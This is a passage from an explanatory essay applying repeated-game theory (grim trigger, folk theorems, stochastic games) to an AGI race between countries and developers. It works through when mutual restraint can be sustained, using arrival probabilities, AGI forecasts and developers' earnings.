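To find out what a pair of choices is worth if neither country ever changes pace, let q be a country's expected total from now until AGI. With probability h, AGI arrives in this round and the country receives u. Otherwise it receives v and is back where it started, with a future still worth q:

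q = hu + (1 − h)(v + q)

Moving the terms with q to one side gives hq = hu + (1 − h)v, and dividing by h gives

q = u + ((1 − h)/h)v

The fraction (1 − h)/h is the expected number of rounds that pass without AGI. When h is 0.2, AGI arrives in the fifth round on average, so a country can expect four interim payoffs. Each country's expected total is then 60 + 4 × 3 = 72 under lasting mutual restraint and 55 + 4 × 1 = 59 under lasting mutual acceleration.

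The AGI payoff counts in full at every value of h, because the model assumes that AGI will arrive eventually and doesn't discount later payoffs. For a country that never changes pace, a lower h therefore only adds interim payoffs.

### If neither country can respond

Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. A country whose rival has committed to restraint compares 0.5A + 0.5B plus the expected stream of C with 0.5A + 0.5B + M − K plus the expected stream of F. Restraint is the better choice if

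(h/(1 − h))(M − K) < C − F

The left side is the net gain from accelerating if AGI arrives, weighted by the odds that it arrives in a given round. The right side is the interim advantage of restraint. In the running example, M − K is 11 and C − F is −2. The left side is never negative and the right side is −2, so the condition fails at every h. Acceleration has the higher payoff both before AGI and when it arrives, and waiting longer gives the restrained country no way to punish its rival for accelerating.

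If accelerating alone earned only 2 a round instead of 5, the right side would be 1, and restraint would hold for h below 1/12, or about 0.08. At that threshold, a country that accelerated would be giving up a small, steady advantage for a rare chance at a large one.

Abraham and colleagues conclude from this condition that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. This is true if M is greater than K, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the reverse can hold in a stag hunt. With K at 20 and the original interim payoffs, restraint has an AGI payoff 4 higher than acceleration and an interim payoff 2 lower. Restraint then holds only if h is above one third, because when AGI is likely to be further off, the interim profits from racing outweigh the expected loss from racing when AGI arrives.

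Repetition alone therefore does little to sustain restraint. If both countries fix their pace at the start, they are playing a one-shot game with larger payoffs, and the folk theorems don't apply. A real developer would face the same situation if its rival couldn't detect its acceleration, or couldn't change course, before AGI arrived.

### If both use the grim trigger

Now suppose that each country can see what the other did in earlier rounds and that both follow the grim trigger. They show restraint until either accelerates, and then both accelerate until AGI arrives.

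If neither breaks the agreement, each expects

0.5A + 0.5B + ((1 − h)/h)C

A country that breaks it gets everything it would have got from mutual acceleration, plus a bonus for having the first round to itself. If AGI arrives in that round, the bonus is M, because the country was racing against a restrained rival instead of a racing one. If AGI doesn't arrive, the bonus is F − D. The country therefore expects

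0.5A + 0.5B − K + ((1 − h)/h)D + hM + (1 − h)(F − D)

Restraint is the better choice if the first total is greater than the second, which simplifies to

K + ((1 − h)/h)(C − D) > hM + (1 − h)(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses when the agreement collapses. It loses K in full, because AGI will arrive at some point and both countries will then be accelerating. It also loses C − D in every round before that. The right side is the expected bonus from one round of surprise. M is multiplied by h because the advantage lasts only until the rival responds, and AGI may well not arrive before then.

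In the running example, the condition is

5 + 2(1 − h)/h > 16h + 4(1 − h)

Multiplying by h and collecting terms gives 12h² + h − 2 < 0, which holds when h is below (√97 − 1)/24, or about 0.37. At that value, AGI arrives after 2.7 rounds on average. The table compares the expected totals for a country whose rival begins with restraint.

| Arrival probability (h) | Restraint until AGI | Acceleration, if the rival never responds | Acceleration, if the rival uses the grim trigger |
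|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87 | 116 | 69.2 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 91 | 65.4 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 82.7 | 64.9 |
| 0.4 | 64.5 | 78.5 | 65.3 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 76 | 66 |

At h = 0.2, the prospect of the rival's response cuts the value of accelerating from 91 to 65.4, below the 72 from restraint. At h = 0.5, there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before the rival can respond, and the threat of a response no longer sustains restraint.

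Restraint is possible even if nobody earns anything before AGI. With all interim payoffs at zero, the condition becomes K > hM, compared with K > M in the one-shot game. It is weaker because a country that breaks the agreement gains M only if AGI arrives during its one round of surprise, but suffers K whenever AGI arrives. In the example, restraint then holds for h below 5/16, or about 0.31. Restraint still requires some shared danger, because if K were also zero, the collapse of the agreement would not harm the countries and the threat of it would deter nobody.

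The ability to respond also removes the odd result for the stag hunt. With K at 20, the left side of the grim-trigger condition is at least 20 and the right side is at most 16, so restraint holds at every h.

But repetition can also undermine restraint. Suppose K is still 20 but accelerating alone earns 40 in a round without AGI. At h = 0.3, a country loses about 24.7 when the agreement collapses but gains 32.1 in the round when it surprises the other. The two countries would have had a stable agreement in a single round certain to produce AGI, but they can't sustain one here because they can also gain by accelerating alone in rounds without AGI.

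### Would the countries carry out the threat?

The grim trigger is subgame-perfect only if a country facing permanent acceleration does best to accelerate too. In each round, accelerating against an accelerating rival instead of holding back brings M if AGI arrives and D − E if it doesn't. The threat is therefore credible if

hM + (1 − h)(D − E) ≥ 0

In the running example, both M and D − E are positive, so the threat is credible at every h. As in the petrol game, no other strategy would sustain restraint in every round at a higher h than the grim trigger does.

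The threat could fail if a country earned more by staying restrained than by joining the race. Suppose some customers pay extra for the one careful supplier, so that E is 2 instead of 0. The condition then holds only if h is at least 1/17 (about 0.06). When h is lower and AGI therefore more remote, a country whose rival accelerates would rather keep its customers than retaliate.

In a footnote, Abraham and colleagues assume that acceleration is the best reply to acceleration. They note that otherwise the country that broke the agreement would return to restraint and collect the higher payoff, but say that the implications are the same. This adjustment corrects the offender's calculation but doesn't make the threat to accelerate credible. The countries are identical, so if the offender would rather hold back against an accelerating rival, the punisher would too. A different punishment would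 still work in this example. The offender would hold back until AGI arrives while the other country accelerates. Each country would be making its best reply to the other, and the offender would still be worse off than under mutual restraint.

The wording of the grim trigger also matters. In Abraham and colleagues' version, acceleration by either country commits both to accelerating. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) contrasts this with a "naïve" grim trigger, under which a player punishes only the other side's defections. A country that broke the agreement would then have to show restraint in the next round, because its rival had not defected, even though the rival was about to retaliate. At h = 0.2, restraint would leave it 4 points worse off than accelerating again, so it would accelerate.

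The punisher wouldn't follow the naïve rule either. If the offender is about to return to restraint on its own, the punisher can overlook the offence and have mutual restraint again from the next round. Magazinnik's *Repeated Games* shows that, in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player patient enough to be deterred by the threat is also too patient to carry it out, except exactly at the threshold. At h = 0.2, overlooking the offence is worth 72 to the punisher and retaliating is worth 65.4. The full grim trigger avoids this problem because the offender will accelerate again whatever the punisher does, so the punisher gains nothing by overlooking the offence.

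This solution is somewhat artificial. Once both countries are racing, each expects 59 at h = 0.2, but would expect 72 if they agreed to resume restraint. Magazinnik points out that players have an obvious incentive to renegotiate, and that a single mistake ends cooperation under the grim trigger. But if countries expect to be forgiven at once, they have little reason not to accelerate.

Slantchev describes a compromise called limited retaliation, in which both players defect for a set number of rounds after any defection and then cooperate again. In the running example, one round of mutual acceleration is never enough to deter a country. Two rounds are enough if h is below about 0.195, and five are enough if it is below about 0.34. Five rounds deter almost as well as permanent punishment because the game will probably be over by then. With h at 0.34, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived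 after five more rounds is about one in eight. When AGI is close, limited retaliation therefore loses little deterrence, as long as the punishment is long enough that the game will probably end first.

### The link to the folk theorems

Abraham and colleagues' model is mathematically the same as a standard repeated game if h is the same in every round and doesn't depend on what the countries do, although they distinguish the two.

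As with the petrol stations that might close after any day, the chance of another round, here 1 − h, acts as a discount factor. In any round that the countries do reach, a pair of choices has an expected payoff of

hu + (1 − h)v

So the game has the same total value as an endless game with this payoff in every round and a discount factor of 1 − h. The only difference from the petrol stations is that the AGI game ends with a payoff, which the formula includes in the round where it might occur.

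At h = 0.2, for example, a country expects 14.4 in a round if both show restraint, 18.2 if it accelerates alone, 7.8 if it holds back alone and 11.8 if both accelerate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the usual test for the grim trigger applies:

δ ≥ (18.2 − 14.4)/(18.2 − 11.8) ≈ 0.59

The discount factor is 0.8, so the countries can sustain restraint. The same test at other values of h gives the threshold of 0.37 again, because the test restates the grim-trigger condition.

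The equivalence also explains why the first condition offers so little hope of restraint. Countries that commit permanently to one pace face the payoffs of a single round, all divided by h. Dividing every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so they accelerate whenever they would in a single round.

Unlike in the textbook case, h determines both the discount factor and the payoffs in the AGI game. A higher h makes further rounds less likely and makes more of each round's payoff depend on the contest for AGI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) uses the textbook form, a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with probability 0.8. Its payoffs imply a threshold of 0.35, which would be the same if the probability were 0.9 or 0.5.

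In the running example, both effects work against restraint. When h is close to zero, a round's payoffs are almost entirely interim ones, and the required discount factor is close to 0.5. It rises to 0.56 at h = 0.1 and to 0.65 at h = 0.5, because accelerating alone is more tempting when AGI is at stake. Meanwhile, the actual discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the required discount factor had stayed at 0.5, restraint would have been possible up to h = 0.5 instead of 0.37.

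The second effect disappears if there are no interim payoffs. Every round payoff is then h times an AGI payoff, so changing h scales them all by the same factor. The required discount factor stays at 11/16, or about 0.69, and only the chance of another round changes.

This makes the folk theorems less reassuring than they seem. They hold the stage game fixed as the players become more patient, but a falling h also changes the stage game, turning it into a contest over interim payoffs. Abraham and colleagues find that stable cooperation is possible when h is low enough, provided that C is greater than D. If C were not greater than D, a more distant AGI might make the countries more patient without giving them any cooperation worth protecting.

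Countries may also discount the future out of ordinary impatience. If each gives the next round a weight of δ even when it is certain to happen, the discount factor becomes δ(1 − h) and the round payoffs stay the same. With δ at 0.8, the threshold in the running example falls from 0.37 to about 0.24. Governments that care mainly about the next election could therefore fail to sustain restraint at an arrival probability where more patient governments could succeed.

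As with the petrol stations, mutual restraint is only one of many possible equilibria, and an agreement can also favour one side. Suppose h is 0.2 and a public lottery lets one country accelerate alone in a fifth of the rounds, while both show restraint in the rest. The favoured country expects about 76 and the other about 65. If the agreement collapsed, each would expect 59, so neither gains by breaking it. The two countries could therefore agree that restraint is worthwhile but disagree about how much each should show.

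All of these results depend on a constant arrival probability. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) defines absorbing games, which can reach a permanent end state, so that the chance of ending may depend on what the players do. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where the game ends with a disaster instead of AGI. In the RAND model, acceleration improves a country's chance of coming first but doesn't bring AGI closer. If it did, a country that broke the agreement would also shorten the time in which its rival could punish it.

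## How does the chance of AGI arriving change the answer?

In the RAND model, the arrival probability h is fixed. In practice, it depends on how long a round lasts and how close AGI is, and developers may raise it by accelerating. Two countries that can respond to each other quickly may sustain restraint even if AGI is only a couple of years away. But restraint can collapse if both can foresee when AGI is about to arrive, or if acceleration brings AGI closer and they want it soon.

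### Response time

A round in the RAND model has no fixed length in months or years. Under the grim trigger, a country that breaks the agreement accelerates alone for exactly one round before its rival accelerates too, so a round lasts as long as the rival needs to notice the acceleration and change its own pace. This is the response time, Δ.

The other quantity is the hazard rate λ, here the rate at which AGI arrives. In any very short stretch of time, the chance of AGI is λ times the length of the stretch. Over a whole response time, it is

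h = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, so the average wait for AGI is two years. Suppose also that the running example's interim payoffs (3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual acceleration, 5 for accelerating alone) are per year, so a six-month round yields half as much. The table gives the two sides of the grim-trigger condition. Restraint holds if the loss exceeds the gain.

| Response time | Arrival probability (h) | Loss when the agreement collapses | Gain from one round of surprise |
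|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.39 | 8.08 | 8.72 |
| 6 months | 0.22 | 8.52 | 5.10 |
| 1 month | 0.04 | 8.92 | 0.97 |

Restraint holds if the countries can respond within about eleven months, so it holds at six months but fails at a year. A faster response shrinks the gain from accelerating alone almost in proportion, because the country has less time to win or to earn extra income. It hardly changes the loss from the race that follows, which lasts until AGI arrives either way. If λ doubled to 1 a year, the break-even response time would fall to about five months.

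Benoît and Krishna (1998) prove a general result of this kind in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*. Even in a game that lasts a year, players who can revise their moves often enough can reach almost any outcome that a folk theorem allows, as long as they still have something to threaten each other with at the end. With such frequent revisions, each move affects so little of the year's payoff that a small threat is enough.

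### From forecasts to probabilities

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If the median is T years away and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting through T years without AGI is one half, so the chance of AGI in a single year is

h = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, Lee (2026) compares the events that different groups are trying to predict. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth expert on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast in a spring 2026 survey was 2050. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, instead forecasts an automated coder, an AI that could take over the coding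 at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, expects an automated coder in 2028.

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of nearly 2,000 people, falls between them. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*, its forecasters in early 2026 gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Metaculus's main question on general AI uses a broad test that includes passing a long adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions.

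The table converts these dates into yearly probabilities. The last column gives the longest response time at which restraint would hold, given the running example's payoffs.

| Forecast | Event | Years to the median | Chance per year | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel | AI better than top experts at most non-physical tasks | 24 | 2.8% | 22 years |
| Metaculus | General AI that passes a set of tests | 7 | 9.4% | 5.8 years |
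| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 2 | 29% | 1.4 years |

The yearly probabilities differ by a factor of ten, partly because the forecasts are for different events. An automated coder is not AGI, though it might lead there quickly. With these payoffs, countries that could respond within a year would sustain restraint under any of the three forecasts. The payoffs are invented, so the last column only illustrates the calculation. If the temptation to accelerate were larger, countries would have to respond faster to sustain restraint.

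Some forecasts can't be converted because it's unclear what event the probability refers to. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

The LEAP median may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had greatly underestimated it and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it.

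A median also doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. The Metaculus forecast includes a second date, so it can be checked against a constant hazard. With a median seven years away, a constant hazard implies a 26 per cent chance of AGI within three years, close to the forecasters' 25 per cent. But someone with the same median might think AGI almost impossible for five years and much more likely in the two after that.

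Uncertainty can also make the estimated hazard fall. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of AGI is 40 per cent or 2 per cent. Its estimate for the first year should be 21 per cent. If five years pass without AGI, the higher figure looks much less plausible, and the estimate for the next year falls to about 5 per cent. In the running example, restraint becomes easier to sustain as h falls.

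### If AGI becomes more likely over time

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that h may change as technology advances, for example because each round builds on earlier research. A rising h is more dangerous than one that stays at its current level, because countries can anticipate the rise.

Suppose that h is only 0.1 in each of the first nine rounds, but both countries know that AGI will certainly arrive in the tenth if it hasn't already. The tenth round is then a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so both accelerate. By backward induction, they accelerate in every earlier round too. In the ninth, for example, restraint can't change what happens in the tenth, and accelerating against a restrained rival gains 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9. Restraint would have been easy to sustain if h had stayed at 0.1 indefinitely.

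A faster response doesn't solve this problem, because if AGI is certain to arrive on a known date, the last round contains the whole prize even if it lasts only a day. When AGI arrives at a constant hazard rate, by contrast, a shorter round carries a smaller chance of winning the prize.

The countries don't need to know the exact date either. As in Becker and Cudd's argument, it is enough to know that h will rise to a high level and stay there. At h = 0.65, accelerating against a restrained rival gains 7.85 in the current round. The best and worst possible futures differ in value by at most about 18.2, and the game has a 35 per cent chance of continuing, so promises and threats about later rounds are worth at most 6.4, less than the gain from accelerating. Both countries therefore accelerate once h reaches this level, and if they can foresee this, they accelerate from the start.

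Restraint can still survive some rises in h. Benoît and Krishna illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and the chance of another round falls gradually towards one half without ever reaching it. If a player who defects alone earns 4, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least one half, so patient players can sustain it. If defecting alone earns 5, they need at least 0.6. The chance of another round eventually drops below that for good, so the players defect from then on and, by backward induction, in every earlier round too. Similarly, if h in the running example rises from 0.1 and levels off at 0.3, restraint survives.

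Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study the harder case in which the chance of another round falls towards zero. In the AGI race, this means that h approaches 1, although no round is certain to be the last. As Benoît and Krishna explain, cooperation still unravels if the players have a finite number of actions and the stage game has only one equilibrium. Any departure from that equilibrium lowers a player's payoff by at least some fixed amount, and eventually future rounds are too unlikely to make up for that loss. The same result applies to the RAND model, in which each country has two actions, whenever its stage game is a prisoner's dilemma.

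The result changes if players can choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose developers can set any speed, and that in a single round each would choose a fast speed below the maximum. If both instead go slower by a small amount e, each gains from the other's slowing in proportion to e. A developer that sped up again would gain only in proportion to e², because a small change near its best speed barely affects its own payoff. When e is tiny, this second gain is far smaller than the first, so even a remote chance of another round can be enough to keep both at the slower speed.

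The amount of restraint possible in one round therefore depends on the square root of the restraint expected in the next round, multiplied by the chance of reaching it. Following this relationship through all later rounds gives Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition. If δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on are the chances of continuing, some restraint can survive only if the sum

(ln δ₁)/2 + (ln δ₂)/4 + (ln δ₃)/8 + …

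doesn't fall to minus infinity. Each later round counts half as much as the one before, which makes the condition surprisingly lenient. It is met even if the chance of continuing halves every time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. It fails if the chance is squared every time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256.

Restraint in late rounds may be very slight, but the threat of losing it can deter developers from speeding up in earlier rounds. Benoît and Krishna show that slight cooperation at the end can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, provided that players are patient and many rounds come first. This argument requires smooth payoffs and a one-round equilibrium below full speed. If each developer would want to go at full speed, even a small slowdown would reduce its payoff in proportion to the size of the slowdown, and the argument would fail.

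Unravelling also stops if the last round has more than one equilibrium, as in the long games with a known end studied in *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985). With K at 20 instead of 5, the round in which AGI is certain to arrive is a stag hunt, so mutual restraint can hold even in that round. Restraint can therefore survive a known deadline as well as an uncertain one if the shared danger is greater than M.

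In their later paper, Benoît and Krishna also suggest how players might create a threat for the last round. The players can pay deposits into a joint account, and at the end each proposes a way to divide the money. They receive nothing unless the two proposals match. Since any division they agree on is an equilibrium, they can plan to split the money equally if both have cooperated and to give it all to one player if the other has defected. The deposits can be small compared with the total payoffs in an ordinary repeated game, but in the AGI race much of what is at stake comes in the final round. With K at 5, each country would need to have more than 11 to lose from its share, and the winner of the race would still have to respect the account after it had AGI.

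Two further results show that cooperation can survive a deadline. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, shows that players can cooperate when each has only private knowledge of the latest possible end, even if their information is very similar. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, consider players who find defection less attractive the longer they have cooperated. If defection no longer pays near the end, they can cooperate in the final rounds and deter earlier defection by threatening to withhold that cooperation. Years of joint safety work might make rival laboratories more reluctant to defect, but the gain from defecting would also have to stay small enough for that reluctance to outweigh it.

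### If acceleration brings AGI closer

Now suppose that acceleration makes AGI arrive sooner, unlike in the RAND model. Let h be 0.2 if both countries show restraint, 0.3 if one accelerates and 0.4 if both do.

Lasting restraint is still worth 72. If a country accelerates, AGI arrives in that round with probability 0.3 and pays 71. Otherwise the country earns 5, and the mutual race that follows is worth 55 + 1.5 × 1 = 56.5. Its expected total is

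0.3 × 71 + 0.7 × (5 + 56.5) = 64.35

With h fixed at 0.2, the total was 65.4, so accelerating has become slightly less attractive. The country is more likely to win during its round of surprise, which by itself raises the total to 66.1. But the race that follows is shorter, so the country receives fewer rounds of income before AGI, which lowers the total to 64.35.

This result depends on countries valuing AGI equally whether it arrives sooner or later. If they discount the future, acceleration has the further benefit of bringing forward a payoff many times larger than a round of interim income. Let δ be the weight each country gives to the next round if that round is certain to happen. Lasting restraint is now worth 14.4/(1 − 0.8δ) and lasting mutual acceleration is worth 22.6/(1 − 0.6δ), where 14.4 and 22.6 are the expected payoffs in a single round.

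| Discount factor (δ) | Restraint | Accelerating first | Mutual acceleration from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 64.4 | 56.5 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 59.8 | 52.6 |
| 0.9 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 49.1 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 49.1 | 43.5 |

Restraint now requires a δ of about 0.95, compared with about 0.74 when h was fixed at 0.2. At a δ of 0.9, both countries would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither could be trusted to keep to it. Below about 0.87, both would rather race, despite the harm a catastrophe would do. They no longer face a dilemma, because an agreement to slow down would leave each worse off in its own judgment.

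The impatience could come from concern for people whom AGI might cure, so it isn't necessarily short-sighted. A larger K would restore the case for restraint. The example shows a difficulty for a treaty to slow AGI down that a treaty to make it safer might not face, which is that delay postpones any benefits from AGI even if everyone complies.

### Folk theorems for games that change

Once actions affect later rounds, the race becomes a stochastic game rather than an ordinary repeated game. In a stochastic game, the payoffs in each round depend on a state that the players' actions can change. The state could be how advanced each firm's technology is, for example. In the AGI race, one state is "no AGI yet" and the others differ by who has won.

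*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to games of this kind. The two main later papers on players who see only an imperfect public signal of what the others have done are *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) and *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009), both of which appeared in journals in 2011. These theorems don't apply to AGI.

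All three need the players' long-run prospects to be the same whatever state they start from. The usual way to guarantee this is irreducibility, which means no single player can prevent the game from eventually moving from any state to any other. Fudenberg and Yamamoto mention a model in which firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting. The lead can change hands, so a very patient firm cares little about who is ahead today.

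In the RAND model, AGI is a permanent state. Once one country wins, it has 100 and its rival has 20, and no later action can reverse their positions. Hörner and colleagues warn that games with permanent states can behave in remarkably complex ways. Fudenberg and Yamamoto explain why no folk theorem could cover all of them. Any game played once can be described as the first round of a stochastic game that then moves to a permanent state, so a theorem covering every such game would have to imply cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

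Patience also has less effect when the state can change permanently. In an irreducible game, players who barely discount the future lose almost nothing by waiting for a state to return, but waiting doesn't undo AGI. In the running example with h fixed at 0.5, restraint fails even though the countries don't discount at all, because half of the time there is no next round.

Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, use an approach that suits AGI better. They prove a folk theorem for games in which players respond more and more quickly while the yearly discount rate and the yearly chance of a change of state stay fixed. Their examples include firms that can adjust research spending every day while breakthroughs come rarely, and the first firm to achieve a breakthrough may capture the market forever. The outcomes that players can sustain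 still depend on the current state, so the theorem applies to what rivals can sustain before the race is won and does not show that the loser can recover afterwards.

The theorem requires fast responses instead of extreme patience, but players can respond only to what they observe. Pęski and Wiseman assume that everyone sees the state and a public signal of recent actions, and that the signals are informative enough to identify who has departed from the agreement. If the state included how close a developer is to AGI, secret progress would violate both assumptions.

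Fast responses also can't sustain restraint if countries prefer a lasting race. When responses are almost instant, a country gains almost nothing by accelerating first, so it compares lasting restraint with a lasting race. Suppose the hazard rate of AGI is 0.2 a year under restraint and 0.4 in a race, with the running example's payoffs. Countries then prefer restraint if they discount the future by less than 17.5 per cent a year. Above that rate they would race, however quickly each could respond to the other.

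### Is there only one decisive round?

A common objection to applying repeated games to AGI is that only one round of the race matters. *Why AGI is not like climate change (2025)*, a blog post, contrasts AGI with overfishing. Countries can punish each other for overfishing year after year, and cheating becomes less profitable as the stock dwindles. The post argues that an AGI race may instead be a single round in which the first to finish locks in its lead. If the winner controlled its AGI, its rivals would have no equivalent of a nuclear second strike.

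Cooperation can last even if the temptation to defect never shrinks, as the petrol stations show. The post concludes that the AGI race remains a prisoner's dilemma because this temptation never shrinks. Its objection therefore depends on there being no later rounds, not on the size of the prize alone.

Countries can also make many decisions before AGI arrives, even if it arrives only once, as in the RAND model. Retaliation may be useless after AGI arrives, so it has to come before then, and whether a country can retaliate in time depends on how quickly it can respond. If AGI arrives at a rate of λ = 0.5 a year, a country that needs ten years to respond almost certainly faces a single decisive round, while one that needs a month has a 96 per cent chance of responding in time.

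The objection is stronger if developers can recognise the decisive round when they reach it. If both sides will know when a final training run is about to produce AGI, neither will be able to deter the other at that point. If they expect this from the beginning, restraint can unravel long before then, and the race behaves as if it had only one round. Restraint is easier to sustain when developers can't tell whether they are one breakthrough away or five, because they then face something closer to a constant chance of AGI arriving in each round.

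One reply is that there may be no such moment. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes disruption from AI as a process already under way rather than a threshold event. It estimates that even if all progress stopped, institutions and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb the systems already in use. If AGI spreads this way, a country that falls behind can still retaliate after the first system appears. Suppose h is 0.5, but only half of the breakthroughs settle the contest and the rest yield a payoff no larger than that of ordinary progress. The effective arrival probability is then 0.25, which is low enough for restraint to hold in the running example.

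However, slow economic change is weak evidence that military power will also change slowly. A system might take years to transform hospitals but give its owner a decisive advantage in cyberattacks within weeks. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so the reply contradicts a premise of their model and does not show that the model leads to restraint.

Another reply is that several developers may reach AGI at nearly the same time. This would make coming first less valuable, though it wouldn't add rounds before AGI. If the gap between the first and second prizes were small enough, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium even in a single round, as in the one-shot game. *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes that the prize may not be real, since a developer that races may lose control of what it builds. That would also reduce the incentive to race,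 but only if developers believed it.

If AGI arrived gradually, more of its value would also come in the rounds before the contest is settled. Less would then depend on the final breakthrough, but a country that accelerated alone might earn much more before it. A large enough profit in those rounds can break an agreement that would have held if AGI itself were the only prize.

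## How much do returns earned before AGI matter?

Returns earned before AGI can determine whether restraint is possible. In the running example, two countries that earn 3 a round under mutual restraint and 1 in a race can sustain restraint at arrival probabilities of up to about 37 per cent. The limit would fall to about 8 per cent if restraint earned them only 1, and if it earned them 0.5, they couldn't sustain restraint however low the arrival probability was. Company accounts from late 2026 show that fast development brings in a lot of money, but nobody has observed what developers would earn if they all slowed down.

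### C against F, and C against D

If rivals can't respond to each other, a country compares its payoff from mutual restraint (C) with its payoff from accelerating alone (F). In the running example, raising C from 3 to 4 doesn't change the country's choice, because F is 5 and C would have to exceed it.

If rivals can respond, a country collects F only once, and the long-run comparison depends on C − D, the advantage of mutual restraint over a race. If AGI is distant, restraint can therefore hold as long as C is greater than D, even if F is much greater than either. If F were 40 instead of 5, restraint would still hold for h below about 0.06.

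The table varies C under the grim trigger, with D at 1, F at 5 and everything else as before.

| C | C − D | Highest h at which restraint holds | Average rounds to AGI at that h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | none | – |

When C is 1, the countries earn the same before AGI whether they race or not, so only the loss of 5 from catastrophe deters them from racing. The round of surprise is worth 12h + 4, which is less than 5 only if h is below 1/12.

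When C is 0.5, each country earns 0.5 more per round from racing than from mutual restraint. At h = 0.2, a country that breaks the agreement loses 5 when AGI arrives but gains 0.5 per round for an average of four rounds, a net loss of 3. The surprise round is worth 6.4, which exceeds that loss, so the country accelerates. Lowering h delays AGI, which only adds rounds in which racing earns more than restraint. Once h is below 1/11, both countries would rather race until AGI arrives than show restraint until then, so the prospect of the agreement collapsing deters neither.

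A larger shared danger can make restraint possible here, but oddly only when AGI is near. If K is 20 and C is still 0.5, the countries can keep their agreement only when h is above about 0.03.

### What companies earn

For a company, the interim payoffs are mainly profits from products it sells before AGI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in October 2026 when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue in the first half of the year was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $693 million, but its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined.

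Anthropic earned this money while the leading companies were all developing quickly, so the revenue is closer to evidence about D than about C. Comparing C and D requires knowing how much of the revenue depends on the race. Suppose two companies share a market worth 6 a round, and racing costs each an extra 2. Each earns 3 under mutual restraint and 1 in a race, so C exceeds D. But if the race produces better models that attract new customers, and the market grows to 12, each company earns 4 in a race and D exceeds C. C and D are equal when the market grows by the companies' combined extra spending, in this case from 6 to 10.

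Much of Anthropic's growth probably came from new customers and new uses, since a thirteenfold rise in a year is hard to explain by people switching suppliers. That favours D. But some revenue clearly follows whoever has the best model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes third-quarter growth of 45 per cent over the previous quarter as a slowdown and blames it largely on unpopular Claude models and an impressive OpenAI model, though seasonal demand may also have contributed. Revenue that moves between suppliers raises F and lowers E, but it doesn't make a race more profitable for the companies as a group.

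A contract that a company has already signed, such as one for computing power, costs the same whether or not the company slows down, so it cancels out of C − D. But it removes one of the main savings from slowing down, and a company that can't pay its bills may not survive to collect the later payoffs. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. Restraint would therefore cost developers less if they agreed to it before signing such contracts.

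### What pauses have cost

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and that its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. The rise is weak evidence that restraint is profitable because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

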